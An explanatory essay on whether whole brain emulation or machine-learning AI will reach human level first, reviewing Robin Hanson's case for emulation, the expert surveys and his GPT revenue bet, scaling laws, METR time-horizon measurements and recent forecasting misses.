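# Why machine-learning progress makes it unlikely that brain emulation will come before human-level AI

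## What does it mean for brain emulation or built AI to come first?

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain into software so closely that the software behaves as the brain would, and for the same internal reasons. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and even the models of worms and flies are incomplete. Emulation is one way machines might reach human-level intelligence, the ability to do nearly all the mental work that people do. The better-known way is to engineer and train a machine without copying a particular brain, as the makers of today's large language models do.

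The order of arrival matters because the world would look very different if the first thinking machines were copies of people. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of emulations, or "ems", guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century. He added that this estimate was not central, because even if ems took many centuries, they would still arrive before human-level AI of the usual kind. Most people who compare the two now expect human-level AI to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, finds almost no overlap between the dates people give for emulation and those they give for human-level AI.

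### Some basic terms

A neuron is a brain cell that takes in signals from other cells. When those signals add up to enough, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels to the cell's synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use. Learning depends on these changes, which are called plasticity. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion.

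A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model. In a digital neuron, it might set how quickly the cell recovers after firing. In a language model, the parameters, or "weights", determine which word the model predicts next. Training is the search for good parameter values. A language model starts with random weights and predicts the next words of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights wherever the prediction differs from the text (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*). Brain modellers similarly tune a digital neuron until it fires like a real one, but they have far less data.

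*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, estimates that the leading AI models of late 2025 had around a trillion parameters. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, emulating a mouse brain would take roughly as many, and emulating a human brain about a thousand times more.

### Three routes

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) divides the paths to human-level machine intelligence into three. De novo AI is built from the ground up. Today's large models belong in this category because their "neural networks" take their name and some early ideas from the brain but are not copied from one. Brain-inspired AI, called "neuromorphic" in Eth's paper and other older texts, uses certain key features of the brain's architecture and leaves out the rest. Whole brain emulation involves scanning a particular human's brain, turning the scan into a model,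 and running the model on a computer.

Brain-inspired AI makes it hard to judge which comes first, because it draws on much the same research as emulation, including neuroscience and computing hardware. According to Eth, brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs more detail and probably more computing power. A laboratory trying to emulate a brain may therefore give others what they need to build an AI that is not an emulation, perhaps by producing a partial brain emulation, which is a working model of some part of the brain.

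If a brain-inspired AI reached human level, neuroscientists could fairly claim some of the credit, but nobody would have copied a brain. It makes sense to classify the machine by what it is, not by which field helped to make it. Emulation therefore comes first only if working human brain emulations exist before any other kind of human-level AI, including brain-inspired AI. Some framings are narrower. Hanson has a bet with Matthew Barnett on which comes first, and the forecasting question about it, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, names only ems and "de novo AGI".

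### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator runs an old machine's programs on a new one by reproducing the old machine's low-level operations. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the idea to brains and defined it formally. Suppose a brain's state *x*(*t*) changes by the rule *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

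Real brains probably fail the strict version of this test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a weaker test, in which the copy's error need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated person could then choose differently from the original, as long as the original might have made the same choice.

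*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete example, a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may become very good at imitating that person's style and opinions. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the same physical trace that the person's brain would use, or report that there was none. More training on the same text would not close the gap, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the internal state of the brain that wrote it.

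Specialists don't quite agree on what counts as brain simulation. In the 2025 guide, Schons called large language models successful "brain simulation models", while the 2026 essay says they are not brain simulators because their architecture is so unlike a brain's. They are not emulations in either account, so a chatbot that convincingly imitates a dead person counts as an achievement of built AI.

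Most definitions of emulation include the phrase "at a chosen level of detail", which raises a harder problem because it leaves open who chooses the level and how fine it must be. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap favored levels around four to six. Level four is a network of spiking neurons, and level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals inside parts of each cell. The 2025 survey still treats the necessary level as an open empirical question.

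This looseness has already caused a public dispute. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had connected a virtual fly body to a model of more than 125,000 neurons, with wiring taken from electron microscope images. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria of success.

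The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that came two weeks after the announcement. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues used deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, to make a network with a *worm's* connectome steer a virtual fly. A worm's nervous system did not evolve to move six legs, so the training presumably supplied much of the control. A model can therefore contain real wiring and move a body convincingly without the wiring being the reason for the movement. By the definition above, Brunton's model is not an emulation of a fly or a worm.

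### What is the least that counts?

Zanichelli and colleagues tried to set a minimum standard for emulation, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". A model that falls short of it is only a simulation, though one that meets it may still be a poor likeness of its original. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, states the criteria plainly. The table lists them alongside the stricter working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation in Schons's guide.

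| Feature | Minimal brain emulation, from Zanichelli and colleagues | Faithful emulation, from Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including cells other than neurons |
| Model of each neuron | At least a point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape | Many compartments per cell |
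| Timing | Scale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | Not on the list | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Chemical modulation | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not on the list | Virtual body |

For a whole brain, the full report defines "approximately all" as 90% of the neurons, while the website defines it as 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

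The missing plasticity is more serious, because a model could meet every item in the middle column with synapses that never change. It could process what it saw and heard, but it could not learn or form new memories, and according to the 2026 memo its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. The survey's team does consider plasticity important. Its short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), includes changing connections in its first description of a brain emulation model, and Schons's essay lists plasticity among the parts that any viable emulation must have. A minimum standard that existing models can hope to reach is useful to working neuroscientists, but it is a poor proxy for a machine that can do a person's job.

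### A human brain, or somebody's brain?

A brain emulation need not be a particular person, memories and all, though popular accounts of "uploading" assume it will be. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as humans do, from an "individual" emulation, which also keeps most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain.

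Schons expects generic brain emulation to come first because no single brain will yield enough data, so researchers will have to pool measurements from many. Hanson's scenario requires emulations of particular people, because most ems in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) are copies of the best few hundred humans, already near the peak of their working lives.

Copies of specific people also depend less on plasticity than generic emulations do. A copy of an experienced accountant would at least start out knowing accountancy, while a generic emulation might have to learn it, which it couldn't do without plasticity.

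Eth placed the generic human brain between brain-inspired AI and emulation proper. Here it counts as an emulation if it runs on the same internal dynamics as human brains, which makes it easier for emulation to count as coming first.

### What an emulation project has to be able to do

The 2025 survey names three capabilities:

- recording brain activity, which means measuring when neurons fire, in a living animal;
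- mapping brain wiring, which today means fixing a dead brain with chemicals, slicing it, imaging the slices and tracing each neuron through the images;
- modelling, which means combining both kinds of data in software, tuning the parameters and testing the result, ideally inside a virtual body.

An emulation requires all three capabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom also listed three in 2008, but theirs were scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. Recording from living brains has since become an item of its own because a map of which neurons connect leaves much of their behaviour undetermined, and modellers use recordings to fill in the missing values. They also need separate recordings, not used for tuning, to check whether the finished model predicts what a real brain does.

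### Three meanings of "first"

In the simplest sense, whichever approach produces the first working system comes first. The forecasting site Metaculus uses "first" this way in its question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), which is about the route to human-level digital intelligence and sets no limit on the system's cost.

Hanson usually means something more demanding. In the 2016 interview, the book's premise is that ems are "the first kind of cheap human level AI", and in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the "age of em" begins once ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs. A working emulation could be far from cheap. The 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation would occupy the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even if it ran at up to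 about five times real time, its thinking would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human's.

Coming first could also mean doing a larger share of mental work. Hanson argues in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that mental tasks vary so much that emulations and other software might divide them up for a long time, with the shares shifting gradually. By this measure, no single moment settles which came first, but built AI is already ahead because emulations currently do no work.

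Unless the text says otherwise, "first" means the first working system. This is the easiest of the three meanings to assign a date to, and if the memo's cost estimates are even roughly right, it also favors emulation more than a test based on price would. To count as working, either system must do nearly all the mental work that people do, including learning. An emulated human brain that ran for a minute without being able to learn would be a remarkable scientific achievement, but it would not settle which came first.

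## Why did some people expect emulation to come first?

Ten years ago it was reasonable to think that emulation would come first. AI programs could beat champions at Go, but none could do an ordinary office job, and nobody could convincingly explain what was missing. But the human brain was a working design, and if engineers could copy it, they would not have to wait for anyone to explain how it worked.

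Robin Hanson made the fullest version of this case, which rests on three premises. First, emulating a brain requires good scans, good models of brain cells and enough computing power, but not a theory of intelligence. Second, conventional AI was advancing so slowly that it was still centuries away from human level. Third, software improves in many small steps, so no team was likely to shorten that time greatly with a single discovery. If all three hold, emulation comes first unless it also takes centuries, and Hanson guessed it would take about one century.

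### Copying without a theory

The idea that emulation is an engineering problem comes mostly from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. They divided the goal into parts, such as scanning and simulation, and asked how far existing technology would have to improve to do each one. Someone writing an emulator for an old games console has to know what each instruction does to the machine, but not how any of the games work. Perhaps someone could similarly emulate a brain by knowing what its basic parts do, without knowing how they produce thought.

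In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson said three technologies would have to be good enough for brain emulation: cheap, fast, parallel computers; scans of individual brains that show each cell's type and connections; and computer models of every kind of brain cell. The alternative routes to human-level AI were to find a powerful theory of intelligence or to keep accumulating better software, which he thought might take centuries.

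The science writer John Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered in Scientific American that explanation is a matter of degree. People understand a good deal about eyes, ears and hands, which exchange signals with the brain, and have built working replacements for many such systems. To replace the brain's own signal processing, engineers would need to know how each type of cell handles signals, but not "why that works at higher levels of organization".

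This also made emulation look easier to forecast. A forecaster could ask how much tissue a microscope scans in a day, or how well a model predicts a cell's firing. Progress in AI was much harder to measure, so Hanson asked the people who had worked on AI the longest.

### How slow AI looked

Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI, where the demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences true, and about 8% as describing something important in the video. Hanson explained in *AI Progress Estimate* that this was impressive to someone who knew how hard the problem was.

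He guessed that in twenty years his own area had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define an area around whatever succeeded.

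About 15 experts answered, according to *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, a comparison by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. The table shows some of the answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The fourth column divides twenty years by the share of the distance covered, which gives the time the whole distance would take at a constant pace.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years for the whole distance | Change of pace |
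|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 | None |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 200 | None |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 100 | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 2,000 | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 200 | Slower |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 200 | Faster |
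| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanation that humans can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 4,000 | Not given |

Most answers were 10% or lower, though a few reported more progress. Boi Faltings, for example, said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level twenty years earlier. In 2012 Hanson had already concluded that AI had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

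In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimated that, at the reported pace, half of the subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries. A broadly capable AI would probably need human-level ability in most subfields, so it would take even longer.

### Many small steps

Even if human-level AI would take several centuries on average, it could still arrive unexpectedly next year. Hanson replied that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that most progress comes from many small advances rather than a few huge ones.

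Robin Hanson worked through the logic in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. If human-level AI depends on a single discovery that could happen at any time and takes two centuries on average, the chance of it happening next year is half a percent, which is high enough to worry about. If it depends instead on a great many small advances, lucky and unlucky breaks mostly cancel out, so the arrival date falls close to the average, perhaps 10% earlier or later. In that case, if the field is clearly less than halfway there, the chance of finishing within five years is tiny.

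As evidence that innovation works this way, Hanson noted that the few most-cited papers in every field get a fairly small fraction of its citations, and that the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but he thought it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also thought earlier booms had produced demonstrations that impressed people just as much at the time.

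Hanson called emulations an all-or-nothing technology. They might be useless for decades and then, once the last part worked, be able to do almost any mental job. So on his account, AI would improve gradually while emulation arrived quite suddenly, and emulation could overtake AI from far behind.

### From 5% to 80%

*The Age of Em* mostly takes the arrival of emulations as given and describes what their economy would look like. In the book, Hanson estimated that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% without that condition. About three years later, around 2019, he raised the 5% figure to 80% in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*.

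One reason was that old technologies tend to survive wherever the work is varied. People still use wood long after steel arrived, and still walk although they have cars. The other reason was Hanson's theory that evolution had made the brain's software far more integrated than the software people write. Programmers build software from separate modules, which makes it smaller and quicker to write, but it "rots" faster as people keep changing it. Hanson therefore expected that matching the brain's software at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time.

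The 80% comes from a bet Hanson offered that, once emulations became as cheap as a typical human worker, they would for a period earn more than some agreed share of world income, and that the book would be a useful guide to that period. He thought the scenario would still be relevant if their share were only 10%. The claim could come true even if other software were already doing most of the world's mental work before the first emulation existed, since Hanson expected emulations to win some of that work back. So although Hanson did believe that emulation would come first, the 80% is not evidence that it would.

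### Objections at the time

The blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson chose an informal survey that suited his views over ones with validated methods. Alexander's *Book Review* nonetheless credits Hanson with influencing his thinking more than almost anyone else he had read. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, mentions the complaint and Hanson's defence that he wanted an "outside view", an estimate based on the past rate of progress rather than on anyone's picture of the future.

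The larger survey that Alexander had in mind did not have a representative sample either. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists four groups with about 550 members in total: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two 2012 conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. People who attend general AI conferences may well be more optimistic about general AI than most. A report on AI timelines by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving criticizes most such surveys because the participants were not mainly AI scientists, were enthusiasts, or were chosen without objective criteria. Its examples of the last problem include "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress".

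In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) pointed out that researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, yet said their subfields had covered only 5–10% of the remaining distance in the last twenty. Both were unlikely to be right unless progress was about to speed up a lot. Grace raised the possibility that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

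Hanson thought the dates were the weaker evidence, because people give overconfident answers about abstract, distant things. In the AI Impacts interview he noted that researchers in one survey gave dates about twice as far off for most people losing their jobs as for computers being able to do nearly everything. He was right about the inconsistency, and it was still there in 2023, when surveyed AI researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116.

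But a larger sample made Hanson's method look worse. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers asked nearly the same question about progress, and AI Impacts extrapolated both sets of answers in the same way. The answers from Hanson's experts implied a median of 372 years from 2020, while the 107 usable answers from the new survey implied 36. When the 2016 survey asked directly for a date, the median answer was also 36 years from 2020, so the contradiction that had bothered Hanson and Grace disappeared, at least for that wording of the question.

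Hanson replied that he had asked only people with twenty years in their field, which explains part of the gap. In the 2016 survey, veterans' answers implied 142 years and those of researchers with less than ten years' experience implied 24, though there were only eight veterans. Perhaps the veterans had a better sense of how hard the remaining problems were. Or perhaps most of the progress was recent, so averaging over twenty years would understate the current pace. Two thirds of the respondents said progress was accelerating, which favors the second explanation.

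*AGI Timelines* raised a different objection, and in hindsight a better one. Taking the median subfield makes sense if human-level AI needs all of them, as it might need both vision and language. But many subfields are competing methods. If one method wins, the others become obsolete, and their slow progress no longer matters. Genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, were already losing to neural networks. The post gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of AI other than emulations.

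Alexander also thought Hanson was too quick to dismiss the effect of research spending. *AGI Timelines* partly defended Hanson, citing a study of 30 countries that he had used in the book. Hanson was probably right that innovation grows less than proportionately with spending, but that is no reason to expect progress to slow down when spending is about to rise enormously.

### The bet on GPT

Hanson also backed his scepticism about AI with a bet. According to the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language*, he bet that GPT, OpenAI's series of large language models behind ChatGPT, would generate less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025. The question's 360 forecasters ended up giving him a 0.1% chance of winning.

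He lost by a wide margin. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was about $1.6 billion near the end of 2023 and $3.6 billion by August 2024, according to figures posted under the prediction-market question *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?*. Even at the lower rate, OpenAI would have earned more than $1 billion in the first eight months of 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 the company put its run rate at $10 billion, including business products, consumer products and sales to developers.

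The outcome of the bet shows that Hanson badly underestimated how soon people would find general-purpose AI worth paying for. It doesn't show that the business is profitable, since OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. It also doesn't settle when human-level AI will arrive, because a billion dollars is a trivial share of world income.

### Which premises failed?

The outcome was not obvious in advance. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, an essay on a short story about an uploaded man, Belkin thinks a sensible futurist of 25 years ago would have bet against both technologies arriving in a lifetime. Digital intelligence has since come from machine learning rather than from brain measurement.

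The premise that failed outright was that AI would progress slowly. Cardie's and Kautz's answers implied that language processing would need one or two centuries to go from its starting point to human level. Fourteen years after Hanson's first post, language models hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Hanson's own survey contained signs of faster progress. The last three experts who told him about a change of pace, in 2015 and 2016, all said that progress had sped up within the previous two to five years. Hanson recorded these remarks, but a twenty-year average barely reflects a change that recent.

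The premise about small steps proved more accurate. General ability came through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, rather than from one team's secret insight, and several rival companies now sell systems of similar ability. Hanson had argued for years that this was more likely than a sudden leap by a single project, and he was largely right about that.

Hanson was wrong about what small steps imply. They make the arrival of human-level AI more predictable but don't delay it, so if the steps come quickly, AI will arrive soon. His forecast put human-level AI late only because of the survey, and without it the argument about lumpiness gives no reason to expect emulation first.

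Hanson was also wrong about how broadly capable AI would emerge. In the 2019 interview he said that the key to intelligence was having many tools, none of them fully general, and he expected the economy to collect them slowly until AI was broadly capable. A single language model can now translate, summarize, write code and answer questions about law, and improving the model tends to improve many of these abilities at once. This is much closer to the possibility, raised in *AGI Timelines*, that one method could make the others obsolete.

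Nothing has refuted the premise about copying, and engineers may well be able to emulate a brain without a theory of intelligence if they have good enough scans and cell models. But the premise no longer gives emulation an advantage. Hanson was comparing emulation with software that people write piece by piece and with theories they have yet to discover. Training a neural network requires neither of these, nor a brain scan, and its makers don't need to understand why the result works.

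### What Hanson has said since

Hanson was less specific about emulations in a later post on AI risk, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He expected AI to dominate the economy sometime in the next few centuries, and wrote that it might come in the form of brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms".

Hanson still expects AI to take decades to have a large effect, by which he means a visible change in economic growth or in the share of people who work. His post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, which appears to date from 2025, uses "GPT" to mean "general purpose technology", the economists' term, and not OpenAI's models. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganize around them. He also predicts that the current AI boom will end in a bust like the ones before it. When a reader suggested a bet on unemployment and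 the economic impact of AI by the end of the decade, he said he would bet on both staying near their usual ranges.

Hanson says in the same post that he isn't following the technical details as closely as he did in the last boom, and doesn't think he needs to. He still thinks transformative AI is likely "eventually", though a falling population might pause innovation before then.

He may be right about the economy. Firms are often slow to change, and millions of people paying about $10 a month for a chatbot doesn't transform an economy. But that concerns how fast AI spreads once it works, and which technology comes first depends on when each first works. If an AI could do nearly all mental work before emulation existed, it would have come first even if most offices took another thirty years to use it. A pause in innovation wouldn't obviously help emulation either, since it would presumably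 slow brain scanning too.

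## Why has machine learning advanced without copying the brain?

A language model and a brain emulation both depend on an enormous number of parameters. An emulation's parameters have to match a brain, so researchers must either measure them directly or infer them from other measurements of the brain. A language model can use any set of values that scores well on a task, and training can find one without anyone knowing in advance what the values should be.

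The training algorithm searches for better parameter values in small steps. Each time the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have made the correct token more probable, and adjusts it in that direction. The correct token is already in the text, so no human has to grade the predictions.

Two models trained from different random starting values end up with different parameters but about the same score, and either is good enough for someone who wants a useful machine. An emulation has to meet a stricter standard, because by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition a system with the right behaviour but the wrong internal rule is only a simulation.

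Developers could train machine-learning models on what people had written, without measuring anyone's brain. Text is a poor record of any one brain, but the writing of many millions of people contains a great deal about chemistry, contract law and debugging.

### What a bigger model gains

Developers can also predict roughly how much a larger training run will improve a model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives it as:

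*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that turn tokens into numbers, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) specifies. *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is what *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) calls the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict text perfectly.

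The other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. *A* and *B* set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values were *A* ≈ 406.4, *B* ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is about 6*ND*, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. *EfficientLLM* (2025) describes two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that used about the same compute and divided it differently. The formula gives these values for them:

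| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for few parameters, *A*/*N*^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for little data, *B*/*D*^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |

*E* is the same for both models, so it does not affect the difference between their losses. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.057 lower than Gopher's, so it gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. It also takes less compute to run because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters. In tests, Chinchilla outperformed several larger models, including GPT-3.

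The formula also shows how much compute improvement takes. If a developer always divides the budget in the best way, both penalties shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and removing half of it takes about 90 times the compute. The return is poor but predictable, so a company can decide whether to pay for it before training starts. The formula doesn't show which abilities the model will have at a given loss.

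The law dates from 2022 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since found other ways to turn computing power into ability. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models also reason at greater length, writing out many intermediate steps before answering, which uses more computing power per question but no extra training. Developers also wrap models in "scaffolding", software that gives them tools and lets them work through a long task. Like pretraining, none of these methods requires measurements of a brain. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and scaffolding as the four drivers of recent progress, and finds that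 all of them are still working.

### Why this route is fast

Machine-learning experiments are digital, so a researcher can copy a model exactly, change one thing, run it again and compare the scores, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues could train hundreds of small models because each was another job on the same computers. These experiments showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting this was equivalent to having 1.75 times the computing power for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times for one the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model.

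Partial successes in machine learning are also useful. A model that can write half of a program is worth paying for, and the income buys computing power for the next model. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts the revenue growth of the leading companies at 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, with a still faster pace in early 2026. Emulation is all-or-nothing, which Hanson thought would let it overtake AI suddenly. An emulation project therefore has little to sell until the last part works, and must rely on grants or patient investors until then.

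AI now also helps with AI research. Any resulting speedup is hard to measure, and the evidence for it makes more sense after the evidence on what the models can do.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them while being timed, then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task. The longer a task takes people, the less often the agents succeed. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, and the agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and agents usually finish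 several times faster when they succeed.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit to models since 2023 shows the horizon doubling every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, with a range of about fivefold to elevenfold across the confidence interval.

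The recent figures are much rougher than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks are that long, and for many of the long ones METR had to guess how long a person would take. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As of October, the list gave no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The test is now more or less too easy for the strongest models of late 2026, so the best-known measure of AI progress provides little information about them.

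The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each comes with full instructions and a result that a program can score. METR compares the agents with people new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, who are slower than experienced colleagues. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 12 hours of work in any job. The horizon's growth rate is stronger evidence than its length, and METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

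### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts are another way to judge the pace, because they record what informed people thought likely before knowing the result. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel, predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. Most of the panel expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

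Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If each step of progress multiplies the share of problems solved by the same factor, going from 10% to 20% is no harder than going from 2% to 4%, so models can score poorly on a benchmark for years and then solve most of it within months.

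Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from a belief that answering hard questions with known answers was far from having new ideas.

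These results don't show that AI is equally close to human level in everything. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a proof is either valid or not, and a program can often check which. Most offices have no program that can check their work this way. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right.

Some people also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At the revised figure, the scenario was about a third too fast, which is a small error compared with Hanson's forecast of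 centuries.

### AI's contribution to AI research

For years the evidence that AI speeds up its own development was poor, and some of it suggested the opposite. METR (2026) reported an experiment in which developers in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). By early 2026 METR thought AI was probably making developers faster, but a follow-up gave only very weak evidence. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

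METR then sent a team to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for eleven weeks ending on October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, which put in the hours of two or three full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

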